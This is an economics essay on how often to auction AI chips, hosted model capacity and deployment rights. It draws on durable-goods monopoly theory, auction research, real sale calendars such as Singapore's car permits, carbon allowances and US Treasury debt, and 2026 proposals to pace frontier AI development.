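The two-sale example assumes that the first buyer expects a price of $4 million next time even if it waits, which may be wrong when there are only two buyers. Berbeglia, Sloan and Vetta (2014), in *The Effect of a Finite Time Horizon in the Durable Good Monopoly*, study a seller that knows what each of a few buyers would pay. In that setting, if the $10 million buyer waited, both buyers would still be there at the last sale, and the developer would earn more by selling to one buyer for $10 million than to both for $4 million each. Waiting would gain the $10 million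 buyer nothing, so it would pay $10 million at once. The example therefore suits a market with many small deployers of each kind, none of which can change the next price by waiting.

With a few large buyers, repeated sales can even help the seller. In an example from Berbeglia and colleagues, four buyers value a good at 100, 85, 80 and 50. The best single price is 80, which earns 240. With two sales, the seller can sell to the top two buyers at 80 and then to the other two at 50, earning 260. The third buyer waits because it would gain nothing by buying at 80. Berbeglia and colleagues also prove that a seller with a limited number of sales can never earn more than twice its single-price profit, as long as buyers with higher values buy no later than those with lower values.

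### How far it applies to chips and models

Chips last for years, but a chipmaker cannot quickly make enough of them to supply the whole market. McAfee and Wiseman show that the conjecture fails if adding capacity costs even a tiny amount. Buyers know that the seller will not build a huge factory just to serve the last few customers sooner, so they expect prices to fall slowly and are willing to pay more now. Under fairly standard assumptions about demand, the seller keeps at least 29.8 per cent of the full monopoly profit, however short the gap between sales. Kahn (1986), in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs*, similarly finds that a monopolist sells more slowly than would be best for society when producing faster costs more per unit. New chip factories are so expensive that a chipmaker would keep much of its pricing power without any pacing rule, and requiring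 a gap between sales would probably raise its prices less than in the two-sale example.

The conjecture also applies only weakly when a developer rents out access by the month, because a deployer that waits for a lower price permanently loses that month's use of the model. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) explains that a monopolist earns more by renting out a durable good than by selling it. Buyers have much more reason to wait for a lower price if the right is permanent or comes with a copy of the model's weights.

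A developer can also avoid competing with its own later discounts by selling several versions at once. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) finds that a data broker that can immediately offer a full menu of qualities and prices earns as much as if it could commit to future prices. Similarly, a developer that already sells a slower, cheaper version of its model to customers with little money has less reason to cut the price of the best version next month.

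Bundling can have a similar effect. Whitmeyer (2026), in *More Goods Means More Commitment*, considers a seller with many products and one buyer. Suppose there are 100 products, each worth either $10,000 or $4,000 to the buyer with equal probability. The seller does not know which products the buyer values highly, but the total is likely to be close to $700,000. A price of $640,000 for everything would be below the buyer's total value about 98 per cent of the time. The buyer could still refuse and hope for a better offer, but would then have to wait for all 100 products.

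Whitmeyer proves that as the number of products grows, the seller ends up with nearly all the value, provided the gap between offers doesn't shrink too quickly. If the gap shrinks fast enough, the buyer pays little more than $4,000 per product. A minimum gap could therefore help a chipmaker that sells chips, networking equipment and software together. But Whitmeyer assumes that a buyer's values for the different products are unrelated, while a company that needs many chips also needs the equipment to connect them, so the effect would be weaker than in the theory.

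### Reserve prices and unsold lots

It is hard for a seller to keep an unsold item off the market. If bidders expect the reserve price to drop at the next auction, some who could afford today's reserve will wait. *Sequentially Optimal Auctions* (McAfee and Vincent, 1997) illustrates the difficulty with Christie's wine auctions in Chicago, where regular bidders used to see what looked like the same rare bottles in sale after sale.

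In the earlier example, two companies each value a batch of chips at anything from zero to $10 million. With the best reserve price, $5 million, the seller earns about $4.2 million on average, compared with $3.3 million without a reserve, but only if it never offers an unsold batch again. *Auctions with Limited Commitment* (Liu, Mierendorff and colleagues, 2019) finds that a seller who can re-offer an unsold batch at any moment can earn at most about $3.8 million, by starting with a reserve of about $4.4 million and gradually lowering it towards zero.

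With three or more bidders, such a seller usually does best to sell immediately, with no reserve above its own value for the goods. A high reserve that falls slowly gives the seller a larger share of the goods' value but delays the sale. With many bidders, competition already gives the seller most of the value, so the seller would bear most of the loss from the delay.

A minimum gap between sales makes a reserve price more believable, but McAfee and Vincent calculate that this adds little revenue at an interest rate of 5 per cent. A seller that had to keep an unsold item off the market for a year would get at most 10 per cent of the extra revenue from full commitment with two bidders, and 4 per cent with five.

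Chips lose value much faster than that. If a sale a year from now is worth only half as much as one today, McAfee and Vincent's formulas imply that the seller gets about two thirds of the extra revenue from full commitment with two bidders, and about half with five. But with five bidders, full commitment would raise average revenue by less than 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent with two.

These calculations assume that bidders compete honestly for a single item. A reserve price and a rule that makes it believable are both more valuable when bidders reduce their demand or form a ring. Two cloud companies that face a reserve of $6 million per lot can refuse to bid if they expect a reserve of $5 million next week. If the next sale is three months away, refusing means going without the chips until then.

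The US Forest Service lowers its reserve price by 10 per cent each time a tract of timber fails to sell. McAfee and Vincent find that such a slow decline would make sense only if there were essentially one bidder, which is not the case. They suggest officials may be worried about collusion, since colluding bidders act like a single bidder.

### Dated sales and the value of being first

Stock exchanges process orders one at a time, so the first trader to react to news gets the profit. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a cable, at an estimated cost of $300 million, that cut the round trip for messages between New York and Chicago from 16 to 13 milliseconds. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) examines brief price differences between two investments that track the same share index. Between 2005 and 2011, as traders spent more and more on speed, the typical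 duration of these differences fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit per unit traded hardly changed.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short time, such as a second, and then hold a sealed uniform-price auction. A trader who hears news slightly before rivals then has an advantage only if the auction happens before they catch up. If auctions are T apart and the head start is s, the head start keeps s/T of its value. With one auction per second, a lead of one millisecond loses 99.9 per cent of its value. Traders who learn something at the same time have to compete on price instead of speed.

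A customer that hears about a shipment of chips a day early can get to the front of a first-come, first-served queue. If the chipmaker instead holds a sale every 90 days, on a publicly known date, a day's notice helps only when the news breaks just before the sale, about one time in 90. Scheduled sales would also have removed most of the advantage that some Indian telecom companies seem to have had in 2008. Budish and colleagues add that batch auctions leave a better paper trail for regulators, because everyone knows what happened in each auction.

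Their argument supports selling in batches, but not necessarily with long gaps between them. A one-second gap is long enough for shares, and a one-week gap would probably be enough to end any race to order chips first. Batching also does little to counter information that stays private for months, such as an affiliate's early knowledge of a new generation of chips.

### How frequent trading makes bidders more cautious

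More frequent sales let companies respond sooner when their needs change, but can also make large buyers more cautious in each sale. *Strategic Trading and Welfare in a Dynamic Market* (Vayanos, 1999) models a fixed number of large traders who regularly receive different amounts of a stock and trade to spread the risk, without knowing how much the others hold.

A trader with many chances ahead splits a large purchase into small ones. But the others treat a small purchase as a sign of more to come, so it moves the price further, and the trader buys even more slowly. This spreads demand reduction over time, and Vayanos finds that the total loss grows as the gap between trades shrinks. Doubling the number of traders cuts the loss to roughly a quarter if the gap is fixed, but only to about half when trading is almost continuous. If everyone's holdings are public, however, trading speeds up as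 the gap shrinks, much as Coase would predict.

Du and Zhu (2016), in *What is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?*, add news that changes what the asset is worth. When news comes on known dates and the traders start out alike, the best plan is one auction for each piece of news. When news is unpredictable, more frequent auctions are better, because traders should not have to wait long to respond. If news arrives μ times a year on average and there are n traders, the best number of auctions a year is more than

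(nα/2 − 1/3)μ.

Here α is between 0 and 1, and is lower when traders have more private information about what the asset is worth to everyone. With ten traders and four surprises a year, the formula gives about 19 auctions a year when α is 1 and about nine when α is 0.5, so auctions should be rarer when traders have more of this private information.

A chipmaker can announce new generations on fixed dates and hold its sales soon afterwards. But a seller of deployment rights can't schedule the release of a rival's model, and a surprise like Kimi K3 can change the value of those rights overnight. Du and Zhu's reasoning therefore supports selling deployment rights more often than chips.

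But their formula applies most directly to a resale market, where traders exchange a fixed total among themselves, while a chipmaker keeps adding supply. Their estimates range from thousands of auctions per second for some heavily traded assets to one every few seconds or minutes for the shares of small companies, and they advise trusting only the order of magnitude. *Too Fast or Too Slow?* (Fricke and Gerig, 2015) finds that the best frequency also depends on how much an asset's price moves, how heavily people trade it and how closely its value follows that of other assets, but nobody has good figures of this kind for model rights.

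### What waiting costs

Suppose a factory makes chips at a steady rate and a chip loses half its value in a year. If chips are held until the next sale, they lose on average about 3 per cent of their value with monthly sales, 8 per cent with quarterly sales and 28 per cent with annual sales. A chipmaker could avoid most of this loss by auctioning the next quarter's output in advance and delivering the chips as it made them. Buyers would then have to predict their needs, which may be harder for a start-up than for a large cloud company.

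Hosted capacity left unsold between auctions is lost. Models also age quickly, as GPT-5.6 did. If a developer released a model the day after an annual sale, deployers would wait almost a year for a right to use it.

Less frequent sales are also larger. If a chipmaker replaced 12 monthly sales of ten lots with one annual sale of 120, each bidder would have to raise the money for a year's purchases at once, which favours companies with plenty of cash. A leaked bid or a biased ruling on who may take part would affect 12 times as many chips. But an auditor could examine one sale more closely than 12.

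If sales were less frequent, a company that lost would also have to wait longer for another chance. Suppose a start-up has a one-in-three chance of winning something in each sale, and the results are independent. Its chance of getting nothing all year is 67 per cent with one sale, 20 per cent with four and less than 1 per cent with 12. Real results would not be independent, because the same rich competitors would bid each time. Still, a company that wanted to shut the start-up out for a year would have to beat it in all 12 monthly sales, but in only one annual sale. Allowing resale would help losers, unless the winners were the companies trying to keep them out.

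### Prices from one sale to the next

Prices can fall from one sale to the next even when the goods are identical and nobody cheats. Suppose a chipmaker sells two identical lots in separate auctions with rising bids. Three companies each want one lot and value it at $9 million, $7 million and $6 million. If the company with the $9 million valuation wins the first auction, the other two compete in the second, and the price is $6 million. If the companies don't mind waiting, none of them will pay more than $6 million in the first auction either, so the prices are equal.

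Now suppose the second auction is a year later and d is 0.5. The $7 million company expects to gain $1 million in the second auction, which is worth $500,000 today, so it will bid up to $6.5 million in the first. The $9 million company wins at that price, and the price then falls to $6 million. If the auctions are only a month apart, the first price is about $6.06 million, so a longer gap makes the price fall further. Ageing chips would add to the fall, as would bidders paying extra in the first auction for fear of getting nothing. An investigator who saw prices drop should therefore not assume that the bidders had formed a ring or that the seller had favoured the later buyers.

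A seller also learns about bidders from each sale, and can use what it learns against the winner. *Sequential Procurement Auctions* (Luton and McAfee, 1986) studies a government that buys twice from companies whose costs are similar both times. The government does best if it treats the winner of the first auction less favourably in the second. Companies that expected a chipmaker to do this would bid less in the early sales, as with sealed Vickrey bids. Publishing one reserve price for all bidders, well before the bidding, would limit the problem.

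Frequent sales also help bidding rings, because members can punish a cheat sooner. Suppose cheating in an annual sale gains a company $12 million but costs it $6 million a year in lost ring profits from the next sale onwards. With a d of 0.5, those losses are worth $6 million today, so the company cheats. If sales are monthly instead and each amount is a twelfth as large, cheating gains $1 million but costs about $8.4 million in today's value, so the company stays loyal.

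### Rare sales for chips, frequent sales for models

The case for rare sales is stronger for chips. A few large companies buy most of them, so bidding rings are a greater risk and the chipmaker has more need of a credible reserve price. Capacity costs already weaken the Coase effect, so a longer gap between sales should not raise prices much. Selling future output would keep finished chips from sitting idle. On these assumptions, a sale every few months seems reasonable, although no model gives an exact figure. More frequent sales would be better if many start-ups took part, if they could not predict their needs, or if the chipmaker's contracts prevented winners from reselling.

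For hosted models, the theory favours small, frequent sales of short rentals on fixed dates, because unused capacity cannot be saved for later, rivals' releases are unpredictable and a deployer shut out for a year might not survive. Weekly or monthly sales would still be infrequent enough to remove most of the advantage of a few hours' notice. If only two or three companies could bid, the risk of collusion would be a reason to sell less often.

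A permanent right to a model, or a copy of its weights, is closer to the land in Coase's example. If the buyers are many small deployers, a long gap between sales mostly lets the developer charge more. A regulator might still want a long gap if it needed time to check buyers or watch for misuse after each sale, but it should expect deployers to pay higher prices as a result.

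## Sale calendars and release limits in practice

Governments have sold car permits, emission allowances and debt on published calendars for decades. These systems show what happens to a schedule when prices jump or politicians want to change it. But they differ in many ways besides how often they sell, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of frequency.

| System | Quantity on sale | Frequency | Limit per bidder |
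|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's car permits | Mostly permits freed when cars leave the road | Twice a month | No percentage limit |
| Carbon allowances in the northeastern US | A share of a yearly cap | Quarterly | 25 per cent |
| EU emission allowances | A share of a falling cap, less transfers to a reserve | Most weekdays | No standing limit |
| US Treasury debt | Whatever the government needs to borrow | Weekly to quarterly, depending on the security | 35 per cent |

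### Car permits in Singapore

Anyone who registers a car in Singapore needs a permit, which lasts ten years. The government has auctioned permits since 1990, and its Land Transport Authority runs the sales today. Bidding runs from a Monday to that Wednesday, and bidders can watch the current price and raise their offers. All the winners in a category pay one Singapore dollar more than the highest losing bid. If 500 permits are on sale and the 501st-highest bid is S$90,000, each winner pays S$90,001.

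The authority sets the quota every quarter, mainly from the number of cars taken off the road. Since 2018 it has allowed no growth in the number of cars. Permits last ten years, so a period with few new permits tends to lead to another a decade later.

Frequent sales have not kept prices steady. In Singapore, a permit for a small car cost S$2 at one sale in November 2008, during the financial crisis, and S$106,000 in October 2023. By January 2024 the price had dropped to about S$65,000. When supply is fixed, the price moves with demand however often sales take place, so a chipmaker with fixed output should expect its prices to move too.

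High prices in 2023 led to pressure to change the schedule. The authority moved permits forward from later years, when it expected a surplus, and in October 2024 it promised up to 20,000 extra permits over several years. Ministers resisted calls to give priority to groups such as families with young children, partly because people would disagree about whose need was greatest. Such priority would have required the kind of judgments that officials made in American radio hearings.

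Singapore has also had to change its rules to protect ordinary buyers. It had reserved one category for cars with small engines, but makers of expensive cars began selling models that qualified, so in 2014 the authority added a limit on engine power. In 2022 it raised the deposit on a motorcycle permit from S$200 to S$800 and halved the time a winner had to use the permit, to discourage dealers from speculating. A seller of chip batches could require a large deposit and cancel lots that the winner did not collect on time.

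### Carbon allowances in America and Europe

Power plants in a group of northeastern American states must hold an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The states have sold allowances jointly since 2008 through the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, in quarterly sealed-bid auctions in which all winners pay the same price. A bidder and its affiliates together may buy no more than 25% of the allowances in an auction.

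The rules fix a reserve price and the conditions for changing the quantity. From late 2010 to the end of 2012, the allowances that sold went for the reserve price, just under $2, and many others went unsold. The states did not cut the reserve to sell them. A published rule seems to have been enough to make the reserve believable with three months between sales, although the theory of sale gaps suggests that a seller needs a long wait.

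If the price reaches an upper trigger, the states release a limited number of extra allowances. In March 2024, when the trigger was $15.92, buyers took all 8.4 million extra allowances for the year, and the price settled at $16.00. With none left, the price rose to $21.03 in June and $25.75 in September. The extra allowances held the price down only until they ran out, but no official had to decide when to release them. A chipmaker could likewise promise to release stored chips at a stated price, though storing chips would cost more than storing allowances because chips lose value as they age.

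A governor who dislikes the system cannot easily change an auction's date, but can try to withdraw the state. New Jersey left at the end of 2011 and returned in 2020, and Virginia left at the end of 2023.

The European Union sells carbon allowances in uniform-price auctions on most weekdays. Missing one auction matters little, because a company can usually bid later that week or buy from a trader the same day. Small polluters often buy from banks and never bid. This works because allowances are identical and easy to resell, which is less true of chips and may not be true of deployment rights, depending on their terms.

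European prices have swung widely too, from about €3 in April 2013 to more than €100 in February 2023. The biggest disputes have been about how many allowances to sell. In 2012, when there were far more allowances than companies needed, the European Commission proposed postponing the sale of 900 million of them. The European Parliament rejected the plan in April 2013, which sent the price down to about €3, then approved a revised version in July. The postponed allowances were due back on sale in 2019 and 2020, but lawmakers decided in 2015 to put them in a reserve instead. A decade after the Commission's proposal, the EU brought sales forward to help raise €20 billion for replacing Russian fossil fuels.

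### The Treasury's debt calendar

Until the 1970s, the US Treasury often decided case by case which notes and bonds to sell and when. It then moved to a policy it calls "regular and predictable". It now sells most short-term bills every week, two-year notes every month, and new ten-year notes every quarter, with further sales of the same ten-year notes in between. Every February, May, August and November, it announces its plans for the coming quarter. Officials believe investors accept lower interest when they can plan ahead, though that effect is hard to separate from other influences on interest rates.

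To accommodate small bidders, the Treasury also lets an investor order up to $10 million of a security without naming a price. The investor receives the full amount at the price the auction sets. The Treasury subtracts these orders from the amount for sale before it ranks the other bids.

This could work for chips. In the example at the start, ten lots were on sale. One company bid for six lots at $4 million each, a second for three at $3.5 million and a third for four at $3 million. If two start-ups each order a lot without naming a price, eight lots are left. The first company takes six and the second takes two, so the clearing price, which the start-ups also pay, is $3.5 million instead of $3 million. The start-ups no longer need to guess what a large cloud company will bid, but they still need the money to pay for their lots.

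The calendar has not kept politics out altogether. In 2024 Republican critics accused the Treasury of selling more short-term bills to hold down long-term interest rates before an election, which officials denied. One of the critics, Scott Bessent, became Treasury secretary in 2025 and at first left the planned sizes of note and bond auctions unchanged. An abrupt change would have damaged the investors' trust that the government depends on, and its need for that trust is probably a better protection than any rule. A chipmaker with years of orders waiting would have less to fear from annoying its buyers.

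### Who may change a date

A seller or official can get round a calendar by postponing a sale, changing the quantity or declaring an emergency, though all of these also have legitimate uses. Singapore suspended its permit auctions for about three months in 2020 because of the pandemic and added the missed permits to later sales. The Treasury postponed a sale of two-year notes in October 2015 because it was about to reach the legal limit on federal debt. In October 2001, it announced an extra sale of ten-year notes and held it the same day, after the attacks of 11 September had disrupted trading and left dealers short of those notes.

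But any change benefits some companies over others. If a postponement raises the price of an allowance by €1, a company that already holds ten million of them gains €10 million, while a company that still has to buy pays more, so both have reason to lobby over dates. A delayed chip sale would help a company that was still raising money or waiting for electricity, and an early sale would help one that was ready.

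Even advance news of a change is valuable. On 31 October 2001 the Treasury told an embargoed press briefing that it would stop selling 30-year bonds. A consultant in the room passed the news to an economist at Goldman Sachs, and the bank's traders bought bonds before the public heard. Goldman paid about $9.3 million in 2003 to settle the resulting charges.

The Treasury can change its calendar on its own authority. It consults a committee of bankers and fund managers every quarter, so some of the largest buyers advise the seller on what to sell. The Treasury publishes the committee's minutes and advice, which makes the arrangement easier to defend. A chipmaker that consulted its largest customers privately about the size of the next sale would be much more open to capture.

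Europe's procedure is stricter. Its rules list the grounds for adjusting a published calendar, such as a cancelled auction, and spread the missing allowances over later sales. To postpone the sale of the 900 million allowances, lawmakers had to amend the law, and they allowed the Commission to change the timetable only once. The amendment took more than a year, during which traders could profit from guessing how each vote would go. AI developers could not wait that long, but they could copy the list of permitted reasons and the rule that spreads missing lots over later sales.

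A reasonable procedure for AI sales would let an independent auctioneer postpone a sale on published grounds. The auctioneer would tell every bidder at the same time and set the new date immediately. The missed lots would go into later sales, so the seller could not use a delay to sell them privately. Bringing a sale forward should require more notice than delaying one, because a small company may need time to borrow.

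### The 2026 proposals to pace AI development

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing the frontier", or controlling how quickly developers build more capable models. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) divides pacing methods into limits on resources such as computing power, safety standards that a developer must meet before continuing, and direct limits on the speed of progress.

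The AI Futures Project, which also wrote Plan A and its permits, put forward four options for the United States. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, call them tentative and say they took less than a week to work out:

1. The government temporarily bans any improvement in the most capable models, including those a developer uses only internally.
2. Developers must spend a minimum share of their computing power, such as 70 per cent, on serving outside customers, and another share, such as 25 per cent, on safety research that they publish.
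3. Developers may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. Independent assessors estimate the risk each developer creates, and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

Under the publication rule in the second option, auditors do not need to decide what counts as safety research. A developer that used this computing power to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and would have to share the results with its competitors.

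None of the four options involves an auction or limits how often a developer may sell. Under the second, a developer that now uses 40,000 of its 100,000 chips for customers would have to use 70,000, which would ease a shortage of hosted capacity. But the developer would still choose which customers got the extra capacity, and could give it all to one partner. IFP, a Washington think tank, similarly wants developers to shift resources towards serving customers and building applications, among other uses, if automated research passes a risk threshold.

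In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing progress without halting it. He hoped that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would include a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen this period substantially.

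Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company has also delayed the main training run of its next generation of models by at least six weeks.

Estimates of how long a waiting period would delay AI progress are well under a year. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calculates that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if Anthropic kept to it throughout, and the late training run by only two or three days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence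 by 37 days, and explains that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

A waiting period delays a developer's use of a new model for research but lets the developer sell the model to customers from the first day. Lifland and colleagues see this as an advantage of their similar third option, because the public would probably get a new model before the developer used it for research. Deployment rights would need to apply the same restriction to rival developers, who could otherwise buy access and use the model for the research that its maker had to postpone.

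According to Constantin, Anthropic has limited sales by pausing general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and some launches have slipped. The pause has no set end date, and Anthropic itself judges when the filters are good enough. If it supplied a few chosen customers in the meantime, the pause would raise the same questions about favouritism as the White House's trusted partners did.

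### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics say that slowing the largest companies would entrench them just as many others are trying to catch up, according to Allyn's 2026 NPR report, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei made his September proposals sincerely but argues that they all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The proposals would make competitors adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

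Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. If an evaluator earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk, Karpf expects the evaluator to apply for a job there eventually. An auctioneer or auditor who depended on a single chipmaker for work could lose independence in a similar way.

Defenders of pacing can point to the narrow coverage of the safety rules that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June. The rules would apply only to developers that train very large models and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Companies might try to stay just below these limits, as Hungarian officials did with the values of contracts, but small companies, including start-ups, would at least avoid the cost of complying. The November outline also partly answers the complaint about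 self-regulation, since it would require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders.

Lifland and colleagues argue that limits on computing power would "apply to all frontier companies equally", so a government could not use them to punish a company it disliked. An official could still take a bribe to overlook a violation, but that would be easier to catch than a biased estimate of risk. This fits the earlier finding that favouritism is hardest to prevent when officials rely on soft information. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that it also counts against their fourth option.

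Equal percentages would still leave larger companies with more resources. Under the second option, a developer with a million chips would keep 50,000 for making its models more capable, while one with 100,000 chips would keep 5,000. The rule would not widen this tenfold lead, but it would make it harder for a small developer to catch up by devoting nearly all its chips to research.

Amodei's waiting period is less open to this objection, because it holds back only a developer that has just made a significantly better model. A trailing developer could continue its research with older models and close part of the gap. But the agency could lengthen the wait, and if the rules let it do so for one developer's model and not for another's, it could favour a company without breaking them. Amodei wants decisions to block models to follow "a well-defined administrative process", and decisions to lengthen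 the wait would need one too. Lifland replies that contested judgments seem unavoidable while the science of measuring risk is so immature.

### When a security fix cannot wait

Suppose a developer sells one-year deployment rights on the first Tuesday of each quarter. Three weeks after a sale, someone finds a way around the model's safeguards. The next sale is ten weeks away, which is too long to wait for a repair.

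Companies that already hold a right don't need another sale to get security fixes. The terms can promise them every fix at no charge, and with hosted access the developer can install it for all of them at once. But a developer could describe a better model as a fix and give it to its favourite customers early. Requiring the same version for every holder would remove most of that risk, and an auditor could compare the old and new versions afterwards.

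A company that urgently needs the model but holds no right is harder to help. An example is a hospital supplier whose software has a flaw that only the new model can find. A sales calendar should allow for such cases, but officials would then be choosing the customers, as they did when they restored Mythos 5 to a few companies first.

The developer could make the exception less valuable to a company that did not need it. It could admit emergency users on criteria published in advance, restrict them to defensive work and end their access on the day of the next sale. It could also charge them the last auction price, scaled to the length of their early access. If a one-year right had sold for $3 million, a company admitted ten weeks early would pay about $580,000. An independent body could publish the names of the companies admitted, and the reasons for admitting them, once doing so no longer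 helped attackers.

### When a rival overtakes the model before the sale

Suppose the developer plans to auction five rights on 1 October with a reserve price of $5 million, and six deployers are each willing to pay $8 million. On 24 September a rival releases a better model, and nobody will now pay more than $4 million.

If the developer keeps the reserve, it sells nothing, and deployers that would still find the model useful have to wait for the next sale. If it cuts the reserve to $3 million on the last day, it can sell all five rights, but a deployer that had already given up might not hear about the cut in time. Bidders would also learn to hold back in later sales. Postponing the auction until the next version is ready may be sensible, but a developer that can postpone whenever the market changes could also use that power to wait for a favoured customer.

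The developer could instead publish a formula that ties the reserve price to the prices of comparable models. Europe does something similar when it cancels an auction whose price is far below the market price. This approach suits chips better than models, because many companies publish rental rates for the same chip. For models, somebody would have to decide which ones were comparable, and could choose them to favour one side.

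More frequent sales would help only a little. A model released on a random day would wait about two weeks on average for a monthly sale, and a rival like Kimi K3 can catch up sooner than that. The developer could avoid the wait by selling hosted capacity in advance and letting buyers use the best model it offers to any outside customer. New releases would then need no new auction, and buyers would not be stuck with an outdated model. But bidders would have to guess how good the next model would be and when it would arrive, while the developer's own product arm would already know. To make the sale fair, the developer would have to share its release plans with all bidders, and its competitors would learn them too.
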